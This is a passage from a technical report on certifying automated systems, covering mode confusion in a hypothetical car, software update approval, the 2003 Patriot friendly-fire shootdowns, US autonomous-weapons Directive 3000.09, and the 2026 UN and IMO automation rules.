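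Every switch to the backup is an indirect mode change. The analysts must therefore add the backup states to the Linden's mode table and search the logic again. The car must also announce each switch, though not always with an alarm. If the backup corrects the steering for one second in Pilot, a short message is enough, because the driver's duty has not changed. In Assist, the driver should feel a vibration, because the system has just come close to leaving the lane. If the backup cannot return control to the network, Pilot should request a takeover. Frequent announcements will annoy drivers, but the maker should respond by improving the network rather than hiding the messages, since hiding them would conceal how often the network reaches the limit.

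### Approving updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires carmakers to have an approved process for software updates. The maker must assess whether each update affects a system that has type approval. An identification number called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation the system was approved under, links the software to the approval. Pilot's software would have an R157SWIN. The number must change if a software change requires an extended or new approval, and an inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The number is not useful to drivers, but the regulation also requires the maker to be able to tell users what an update is for and how it changes the car's functions.

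In the United States, a carmaker can send out a software update without prior approval. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add alerts and other controls to Autopilot through such an update. The following April, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Two cars with the same update could therefore respond differently to an inattentive driver.

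An authority can also approve some changes in advance. Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it later. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they bring. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn, although the Act does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. Such plans save time on routine changes, but small changes can add up to a large one. The maker should therefore compare each new version with the one the authority originally examined, as well as with the previous version.

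The comparison also has to take account of what users have learned. In a second study from 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make people perform worse with it, if it introduces errors in cases where they had learned to trust the system. They measured an update's compatibility as

cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

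Suppose the old Assist handles 950 of 1,000 test hazards and the new one handles 970, but the new one fails at 30 that the old one handled. Its compatibility, the share of the old version's successes that it keeps, is 920 ÷ 950, or 97%. The new version is better overall, but drivers used to the old one have good reason to relax at those 30 hazards. The applicant should list these failures and tell drivers about any it cannot fix.

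### A new temperature limit for the Linden

After several Lindens skid on ice in air slightly warmer than 3 °C, the maker raises Pilot's limit to 5 °C. Pilot now requests a takeover earlier as the air cools, and its button stays unlit on more mornings. This cautious change could also create a risk, because a driver who has used Pilot at 4 °C all winter may press the lit Assist button instead and start reading.

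If 100,000 Lindens each make 300 motorway trips a year and 5% of these begin between 3 and 5 °C, drivers will find the button unexpectedly unlit 1.5 million times a year. If the driver then reads while in Assist in one in 10,000 of these cases, that will happen 150 times a year. The maker has to weigh those 150 cases against the skids the change prevents.

| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
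| Predictions from the expected-behaviour document | Yes, for scenarios from 2 to 6 °C | The old answers are wrong between 3 and 5 °C |
| Search of the mode logic | Yes | It is cheap, and some part of the software may still use 3 °C |
| Temperature sensor and timing of takeover requests | Yes, around 5 °C | The car will meet the limit in different places and traffic |
| Detection of pedestrians and vehicles | No, if the maker shows that this software and its computing time are unchanged | The new limit only removes conditions in which Pilot drives |
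| How well drivers take over | No, if the message and the ten seconds stay the same | Drivers have to do the same things as before |
| Whether drivers know the mode | Yes, with existing owners as a separate group | New drivers have no old habit to unlearn |

The last test matters most. It should use owners who have driven the old version for at least one winter, because a test of new customers would not reveal the problem. These owners should get the same notice as everyone else and then find the Pilot button unlit at 4 °C. To meet the 1% limit proposed earlier for wrongly believing that Pilot is driving, the applicant must test 299 such owners and have none of them make that mistake.

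The car's update notice should read "Pilot now needs at least 5 °C. If only Assist is available, you must watch the road." A notice that read "Improvements to Pilot" would be useless. The message should appear for each driver, because the person who accepts the update on a phone may not be the one who drives the next morning. An owner who reads it in June will probably have forgotten it by November, so during the first winter the car should show it again whenever Pilot is unavailable between 3 and 5 °C, before the driver can start Assist.

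## Requirements for autonomous weapons

In Europe, the Linden's maker would need an outside authority to approve a change to Pilot's limits. Outside authorities seldom examine autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, because the armed force that orders a weapon usually also assesses it.

### Who accepts a weapon

Military acceptance has one advantage over civil certification. A defence ministry trains the operators and writes their procedures, so it can require them to learn whatever they need to know to use the weapon, which a carmaker cannot do with its customers. But the ministry may also be under pressure to accept the weapon because it is at war or wants to protect a programme, and it keeps much of the evidence secret.

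Some countries have examiners who are partly independent of the weapon's buyer. Britain's Military Aviation Authority regulates military aircraft, but it is part of the defence ministry, which also buys them. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, but still belongs to the department that wants the weapon. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size.

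Lawyers carry out a separate review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method, and the country does not have to use an independent reviewer or publish the result. Britain, China and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but its defence department requires legal reviews under its own rules.

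Predictability matters in this review because Article 51 of the Protocol forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. If software chooses the target after launch, a lawyer can hardly tell from a description of the warhead whether the attacker can limit the weapon's effects. The lawyer needs something like the Linden's expected-behaviour document, which should include what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator or detects an object it cannot classify. A favourable review covers only the weapon's expected use, and the commander still has to judge each attack.

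### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. MIT Technology Review explained after the war that Patriot's computers classify each object the radar tracks and display the results to the crew as icons on a screen. For identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also sends coded signals to aircraft, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically.

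Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it began its descent, killing the pilot and navigator.

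The Ministry of Defence's public summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), attributes the wrong symbol to the classification criteria. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

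The Patriot battery received no IFF answer from the Tornado for two reasons. The Tornado's encrypted system, Mode 4, had a fault, probably in its power supply, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft could have answered in the simpler Mode 1 if that part still worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. A missing answer could therefore mean an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, or a friendly aircraft that the Patriot crew had no means of questioning.

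The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery had no direct links to headquarters, but people made the decision to fire.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the Tornado's classification and its destruction, and a later US Army study gives less than ten seconds for the decision. The first two figures could both be right, because they measure different intervals. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, so its figure is the best one for the decision itself. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified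 the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

US Central Command found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that its investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes. Two friendly airmen died even though the trained crew followed its procedures and the computer applied its criteria.

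The British recommendations dealt mainly with the aircraft and the airspace. They called for research into IFF failures and closer coordination between the people planning flights and those running operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of failure. A procedure for aircraft without working IFF already existed, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they did not know their IFF had failed.

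### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In Paul Scharre's account of the engagement in *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared while the launchers were on standby, and a commander ordered the crew to bring them to "ready". The system was in its automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is correct, the order had the same flaw as the "+" button on the cruise control, because its effect depended on the mode. In another mode, a human would still have had to decide whether to fire after the launchers were ready.

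The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined both shootdowns and a third incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.
- Air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
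- Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq.

The Board recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing more information between systems, and giving operators more control over what a battery does.

The third shortfall arose largely because ballistic missiles were few compared with friendly sorties. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and US Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The two aircraft represented only one sortie in 20,500, but 18% of the 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have accounted for only 0.2% of engagements. A missile symbol from the same software therefore deserved much less trust in Iraq than in the heavy attack for which crews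 had trained.

An applicant should state the mix of threats and friendly traffic that each firing mode is suitable for, because the meaning of every symbol changes when the traffic shifts from a heavy missile attack to mostly friendly aircraft, even if the code stays the same.

### Vigilance and trust

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked researchers to explain the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory worked on the study and looked back on it in a later report. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put most of the responsibility on decisions made years before the war. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

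Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Over 25 years, Patriot's operators became supervisors of a machine, but training and staffing hardly changed. Crews practised what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

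Testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft in operational trials. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but according to Hawley it never tested this assumption. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

The Army relied on the operator as the safeguard against a known fault, but trained the operator to trust the system and did not disclose the fault. This is a more serious failure than missing a hazard. A certifier should refuse any credit for human supervision until the applicant has given crews false tracks without warning and measured how many they reject.

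Hawley judged these decisions after the shootdowns, when the warnings were easier to pick out, but the next trial gave the argument more support. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Friendly-fire engagements were still "all-too-frequent", and Army evaluators found that current training could not prepare operators for the software's demands. The request to release the software nevertheless contained little about these problems. Army test rules classed soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance, which made it easier to overlook.

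More human control can also make the defense less effective. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. A crew that hesitates over every symbol might let one through. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy attacks would require a largely automatic mode, so operators need to know when the system is in that mode and when the mode no longer suits the situation.

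### US Directive 3000.09

The United States has unusually detailed public rules for autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Neither version requires a human "in the loop" for every attack, although many people believe the directive does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected this belief about the 2012 version.

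The clauses that bear on predictability are more specific. The last column of the table applies them to the events of 2003.

| Clause | Requirement | What the Patriot cases suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a(1)(a) | The weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | Trials should include crowded friendly airspace as well as enemy missiles |
| 1.2.a(1)(b) | It completes attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | The limits should include corridors for friendly aircraft |
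| 1.2.a(3)(a) | Trained operators can readily understand the interface, for instance because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's | An order to make launchers "ready" should show whether the system will then fire by itself |
| 1.2.a(3)(b) | The interface gives transparent feedback on the system's status | An unanswered IFF query should appear with a note that the Mode 1 codes are missing |
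| 1.2.a(3)(c) | Operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Crews should practise stopping an engagement as often as starting one |
| Section 3 | Testers look for unanticipated behaviour, and test again after changes | Crews should learn about every misclassification found in trials |

Clause 1.2.a(3)(b) is weaker than the civil aviation guidance on mode displays because it does not require the display to show what the weapon will do next. This could be a single line, such as "Will fire in 20 seconds unless stopped". An acceptance authority could require it under clause 1.2.a(3)(a), which calls for a clear division of work between operator and system, but the applicant could argue that the clause does not cover it.

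Section 3 has stronger requirements for changes made after the first operational trials. Testers must check that these changes have not weakened critical safety features, and must identify any new operating state. The section refers to a "state transition matrix", a table showing which states can follow each state, much like the Linden's mode table. A change to this table may require new trials of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as an example of what could change a weapon's operating state and so require new tests. A weapon that kept learning in combat would be very hard to field under these requirements. The section does not specifically require new trials with experienced operators, who may still expect the old behaviour.

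Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram AI components with new data. This helps engineers correct faults, but the crew must then learn each new version.

### Exceptions, waivers and secrecy

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces put them into use. The officials must verify, among other things, that operators can readily understand the system, that its limits match the commander's intentions, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

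The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this senior review, including those that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people. Patriot's missile defence role seems to fit this description. Patriot could therefore avoid the senior review because an operator supervises it, even though it has the best-documented failures of supervision of any weapon. It would still need testing, a legal review and an understandable interface.

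The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the basic requirements for testing and interfaces, though urgency could make the testing less thorough.

The directive sets no maximum rate for unintended attacks. Its standard is "acceptable levels" of risk, and a senior official sets the minimum thresholds. Outsiders can rarely see how officials use this discretion. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and reported that a defence official would not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews for months after the new text took effect and learned little more. Secrecy about a weapon's performance can be justified, but an enemy would learn very little from the number of weapons reviewed, refused and exempted.

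### Whether the 2023 text still applies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the department met the deadline, so anyone applying the directive in December 2026 should check the department's website for the current version. A contract or test plan should name the version it uses.

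The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A Patriot crew that watched its missile hit the Tornado and then changed the classification criteria would arguably have met that definition. Weapons need a stricter definition, which requires that corrective action be possible before harm occurs.

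Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire, and warned against compressing the tests. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Congress may also set its own rules. A Senate panel approved some that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In November the Pentagon issued guidance to reform its lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons, Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Like Patriot, these weapons may have to pick out a few hostile objects in a sky full of friendly ones.

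### International positions

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommended restricting them to situations without civilians and requiring effective supervision with time to intervene.

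In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes how consistently a system performs from how well people can foresee what it will do in a real operation. A drone searching unknown tunnels may work exactly as it did in tests, but its operator cannot foresee its route. He treats understandability as a separate property, which depends on the person as well as the machine. An operator can predict that a familiar system will work but not understand why, and so may not know what to do when it fails.

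Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In 2023 their expert group agreed that countries should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The group then received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Drafts from 2025 called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. In September 2025, 42 countries said the latest draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

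A protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 countries have accepted it, so no new protocol can bind anyone before the middle of 2027, whatever the November conference decided. Until then, an acceptance authority has to rely on existing law and its own national rules.

China has proposed banning a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it listed their five defining features: they are lethal, need no human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature concerns predictability. But if the ban covers only weapons with all five, a maker could exempt a weapon by adding a way to stop it.

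The United States and China have put little in writing together. In November 2024, both written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. Even a written requirement that humans be "involved" would be hard to test, because the word could describe an officer who approves each shot or one who switched on the weapon the day before.

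### Predictable to whom

A weapon should be predictable to its commander, but an enemy who can predict it can avoid or deceive it. If a defensive gun ignores anything slower than 50 m/s, an attacker who knows this will send slower drones. A weapon can be more predictable to its commander than to an enemy, because predictability depends on the information a person has. The commander can have a classified document describing the weapon's behaviour that the enemy has not seen. Some randomness can also help. A missile that weaves at random on its way to a chosen ship is hard to shoot down, but its commander still knows its target.

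Friendly forces and civilians are harder to accommodate because they need some of the information the enemy wants. The British inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. An applicant should therefore list what each group has to know and show how the information will reach allies without reaching the enemy. Sometimes this will be impossible, and the weapon then has to be safe for people who know nothing about it.

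### Seconds to decide

The Tornado case showed that a supervisor may have the authority to stop an attack but not the time to find out whether they should. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington about the same problem.

Suppose that checking a doubtful track takes 20 seconds. A supervisor with one minute can check three tracks. If 20 objects approach within that minute, each gets three seconds, and the supervisor can only approve whatever the computer recommends or stop everything. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An applicant who relies on this should show that

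number of tracks × time to check one ≤ time available

for the heaviest attack in which the weapon will use that mode. If the condition fails, the acceptance authority should treat the weapon as unsupervised in that mode, and the important human decision becomes whether to activate it, where and for how long.

### Predicting effects instead of decisions

Nobody can list in advance everything an autonomous weapon will encounter. As with other learned components, engineers may not be able to predict how a neural network will classify each object. Arguably, the commander needs to predict the weapon's effects but not each internal decision. Limits on area, duration and type of target can make those effects predictable even if the decisions are not.

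For example, take a hypothetical group of drones that attacks armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of large farm vehicles for them. Let *ρ* be the number of farm vehicles per square kilometre at the start, and *r* the number that arrive per square kilometre each hour. If the drones search an area *A* for a time *T* and wrongly identify a share *q* of the farm vehicles, the expected number of mistakes is

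mistakes = *qA*(*ρ* + *rT*)

With *ρ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Area and duration | Farm vehicles encountered | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 6 hours | 170 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 100 km² for 15 minutes | 55 | 0.55 | 42% |
| 4 km² for 15 minutes | 2.2 | 0.02 | 2% |

The same network identifies the vehicles in every row, and nobody understands it better in one row than in another. The commander can also inspect a 4 km² area shortly before the attack and may find no farm vehicles there.

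The figures depend on assumptions that often fail in war. The chances in the last column assume that mistakes are independent, but if the network misidentifies one model of tractor every time, a single farm cooperative with ten of them could account for ten mistakes. An enemy may deliberately park among civilians, and people may flee into the area after the commander has checked it. The acceptance authority should therefore ask how quickly the commander's information goes out of date, and set the duration accordingly.

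The limits also differ in how far a commander can rely on them. Conventional code, like that used in run-time monitors, can enforce limits on time and area using a clock and a navigation system. Testers can examine this code separately from the network, although their tests must include jamming and false satellite signals. A limit on the type of target depends on the system's classification of the target, which may be wrong. In 2003 Patriot crews were supposed to fire only at missiles, but this limit did not save either aircraft. The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended would have relied on position instead, so they could have protected a Tornado that the computer had mistaken for a missile.

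Limits make autonomous weapons less effective. A weapon limited to 15 minutes of searching may find nothing, and an enemy who learns the limit can hide until the search ends. The exact limits should therefore usually be secret, but the commander must know them. The weapon should stop when it reaches a limit unless an operator extends it, and the commander should have to approve any extension as a new decision, using fresh information about who is in the area.

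Limits also do not fully satisfy the ICRC, which wants users to be able to explain a weapon's effects as well as predict them. Suppose one of the drones in the smallest area destroys a tractor. This could be the 2% case that the commander accepted, or the first sign that the network attacks every tractor of that model. The commander has to know which before sending the next group, and cannot tell from the limits. To find out, engineers need a recording of what the drone detected and how it classified the object, and somebody needs the authority to ground the remaining drones until the engineers have examined the recording.

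## Judging the evidence and checking it in service

When an authority decides whether to approve the Linden, it has a mode table, a search of the mode logic, recordings of several hundred drivers and the results of detection tests. Different teams produced these, perhaps using different versions of the software. An assessor has to judge whether this evidence as a whole justifies approval, and what the maker must keep checking once people drive the car.

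### Combining the evidence

The usual tool is a safety case, which states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. For the Linden, the top claim could be that, in every mode, drivers can tell which mode is on, predict what the car will do, and intervene in time whenever they have a duty to. The claim is limited to times when drivers have that duty because a driver reading in Pilot has none until the car issues a takeover request.

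Suppose the maker applies for approval of both the original Linden, in which Pilot works above 3 °C, and the town version of Pilot. The results below are fictional.

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected-behaviour document is complete and correct | A reader new to the car predicts its behaviour in 60 scenarios | No errors, after the maker corrected the entry for the main switch | Accepted |
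| No sequence of events leaves a driver reading while the car needs supervision | Model checking with four models of the driver | No such sequence, for a driver who checks the steering-wheel light before looking away | Accepted, if drivers do check the light |
| Drivers know whether Pilot is driving | Simulator trial of first encounters | One of 473 drivers was wrong | Accepted, with an upper bound of 1% |
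| Drivers know how to complete a takeover | Simulator trial, repeated after a change | 3 of 60 drivers thought a pedal was enough. After the message became "Hold the wheel and drive", none of 59 new drivers did | Accepted after the change |
| Drivers supervising Assist can intervene in time | Timing of the attention warnings | Early enough at 110 km/h, too late at 130 km/h | Accepted up to 110 km/h |
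| Pilot misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 in town | Tests with 1,000 different pedestrians | No misses, which supports only a rate below 3 in 1,000 | Rejected |

The search of the mode logic assumes that drivers check the light, and only the simulator trial can support that assumption. If many drivers in the trial had been wrong about Pilot, the search's failure to find problems would have lost most of its value as evidence. The assessor should also look for assumptions that several results share. If every participant received a briefing that dealers don't give, all the trial results are probably too good.

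Doubts also add up, so five fairly convincing reports can make a weak case. Approval of the motorway car depends on five claims, all except the one about pedestrians in town. If the doubts are independent, an assessor who is 95% sure of each claim can be only about 77% sure of all five, because 0.95⁵ = 0.77. To be 95% sure of all five, the assessor would have to be about 99% sure of each. These percentages are judgements rather than measurements.

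Some defects should block approval however good the rest of the evidence is:

- The car can do something that moves it against the driver's intentions or changes the driver's duty, and the expected-behaviour document omits it.
- The car can reach a state in which nobody is controlling it, or in which a driver with a plausible belief is not supervising when necessary, and no signal corrects this in time.
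- The upper bound for a dangerous mistake exceeds its limit.
- A participant made a potentially fatal mistake that the applicant cannot explain.
- The evidence comes from a different version of the software, and the applicant cannot show that the difference is harmless.

### A decision on the Linden

Assist and Pilot come under different regulations, so the authority approves them separately. It should still judge them on a single argument that covers both, because the most dangerous mistake is confusing the two systems, and a file on only one of them could easily leave that out.

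The authority approves Pilot on motorways but refuses it in town until the maker has tested it with about 3,000 pedestrians and it has detected every one. For Assist, suppose drivers look away only when the road is clear for 200 metres, and the first request to look back comes after 2.5 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 238 metres before stopping if it starts at 130 km/h, but only 189 metres if it starts at 110 km/h. At 130 km/h, it would hit a stationary vehicle just beyond the clear stretch if Assist failed to detect it. The authority therefore approves Assist up to 110 km/h.

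It attaches five conditions:

1. The approval covers one named software version, and the maker repeats the affected tests after each change.
2. Dealers and advertisements do not use the name Pilot for Assist or show anyone using Assist with folded arms.
3. The car records every mode change, and the maker reports surprises as well as crashes.
4. Within a year, the maker repeats the prediction test with 299 owners who have had the car for at least three months.
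5. After the first winter, the maker reports every skid in Pilot, with the air temperature.

The last condition would have brought to light the skids that led the maker to raise Pilot's limit to 5 °C.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are now central to the UN's rules on automated driving. On 24 June 2026, governments at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted R185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Both cover systems that do all the driving, such as Pilot, but not assistance systems such as Assist.

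*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the draft of GTR 26. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, which is a set of company processes for finding and reducing risks from development until the cars leave service. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is good enough to rely on. It must also submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After approval, it must monitor the cars and report safety problems, and the cars must store data about their automated driving.

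The texts contain few numbers. They rely more on the maker's management, safety case and in-service reports than on tests with a pass mark, as Japan's representative told the World Forum in March (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). An annex contains a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², according to GlobalAutoRegs, but Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements. A maker therefore has no figure to meet for how many users must know which mode is active.

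One clause about modes requires the system to give "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when a user tries to activate it. The Linden's soft tone when Pilot begins to steer would indicate success, and the message "Pilot unavailable: too cold" would indicate failure.

The two texts have different legal effects. R185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted on R185, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The 13 countries that voted for GTR 26 included the United States, Canada and China. Each country then decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost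 certainly won't write it into its own regulations.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the rules are expected to take effect about a month after the vote. That cannot be right for R185, because countries have until the end of January 2027 to object. According to the United Nations notice, R185 takes effect on the day it counts as adopted, unless enough countries object to block it.

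A guidance document explains how to apply both texts, advises on the layout of a safety case and provides templates for reports. The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding. The UN's working party on automated vehicles has sent it to the World Forum, which is due to discuss it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A maker that wants an approval as soon as R185 takes effect will therefore have to work from a draft.

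### How other rules treat modes and users

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). It covers Level 3 systems, which rely on a fallback user, and Level 4 systems, which don't. China's representative said the national rules are based on the draft of GTR 26, with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). Authorities assess the company and its safety documents, and outside organisations run confirmatory tests, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

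The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's rules on fully automated vehicles that operate within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. The Commission has since amended it, so applicants should use the consolidated version of 24 March 2026 or a later one.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships and sets goals instead of detailed specifications, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory.

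| Rules | Demands about modes | Demands about users |
|---|---|---|
| R185 and GTR 26 | Immediate feedback on whether activation has worked | Clear guidance on operation and limits; a check that a fallback user is ready |
| GB 44721:2026 | Clear status indication; safe activation and deactivation | Monitoring of readiness at Level 3; information on limits and on changes in the user's role |
| EU 2022/1426 (original text) | Changes between manual and automated driving only at a standstill | No driver monitoring; operators may give certain commands but may not drive |
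| US federal standards | None specific to automated driving | None specific to automated driving |
| IMO code | Outputs that the crew can understand and interpret | Crew, on board or remote, who can supervise, verify the system's decisions and override them |

The Chinese standard would require a change to the Linden. After a Level 3 system has stopped the car because nobody took over, the user must restart the car before using the system again. In the Linden, when a driver takes over after such a stop, the system goes to Stand-by and the Pilot button can light up at once. The Chinese rule is sensible, because a driver who has just missed a takeover request may be ill or asleep.

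The EU regulation allows mode changes only at a standstill, which avoids the dangers of a handover at speed. The Linden's Pilot could not meet that limit, because drivers turn it on and off on the motorway. Even with the limit, a driver could still mistake the mode after a stop and wait for a delivery van in manual mode to move off by itself.

The ship code's wording is the closest to the aviation rule. All crew responsible for the ship should be able to "verify system-initiated decisions" and intervene if necessary, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first-ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). A remote operator supervising several ships needs enough time to do this for each ship, as a Patriot crew does for each track. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global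 safety code*, 2026). A working group is due to plan a trial period for the present version from December 2026. The trial would be a good opportunity to measure how often operators misjudge the mode.

In the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars, no federal standard deals specifically with automated driving. A company could therefore sell the Linden without showing the federal government that anyone understands its modes. NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and on the interface between car and user, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

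### Safety cases or fixed tests

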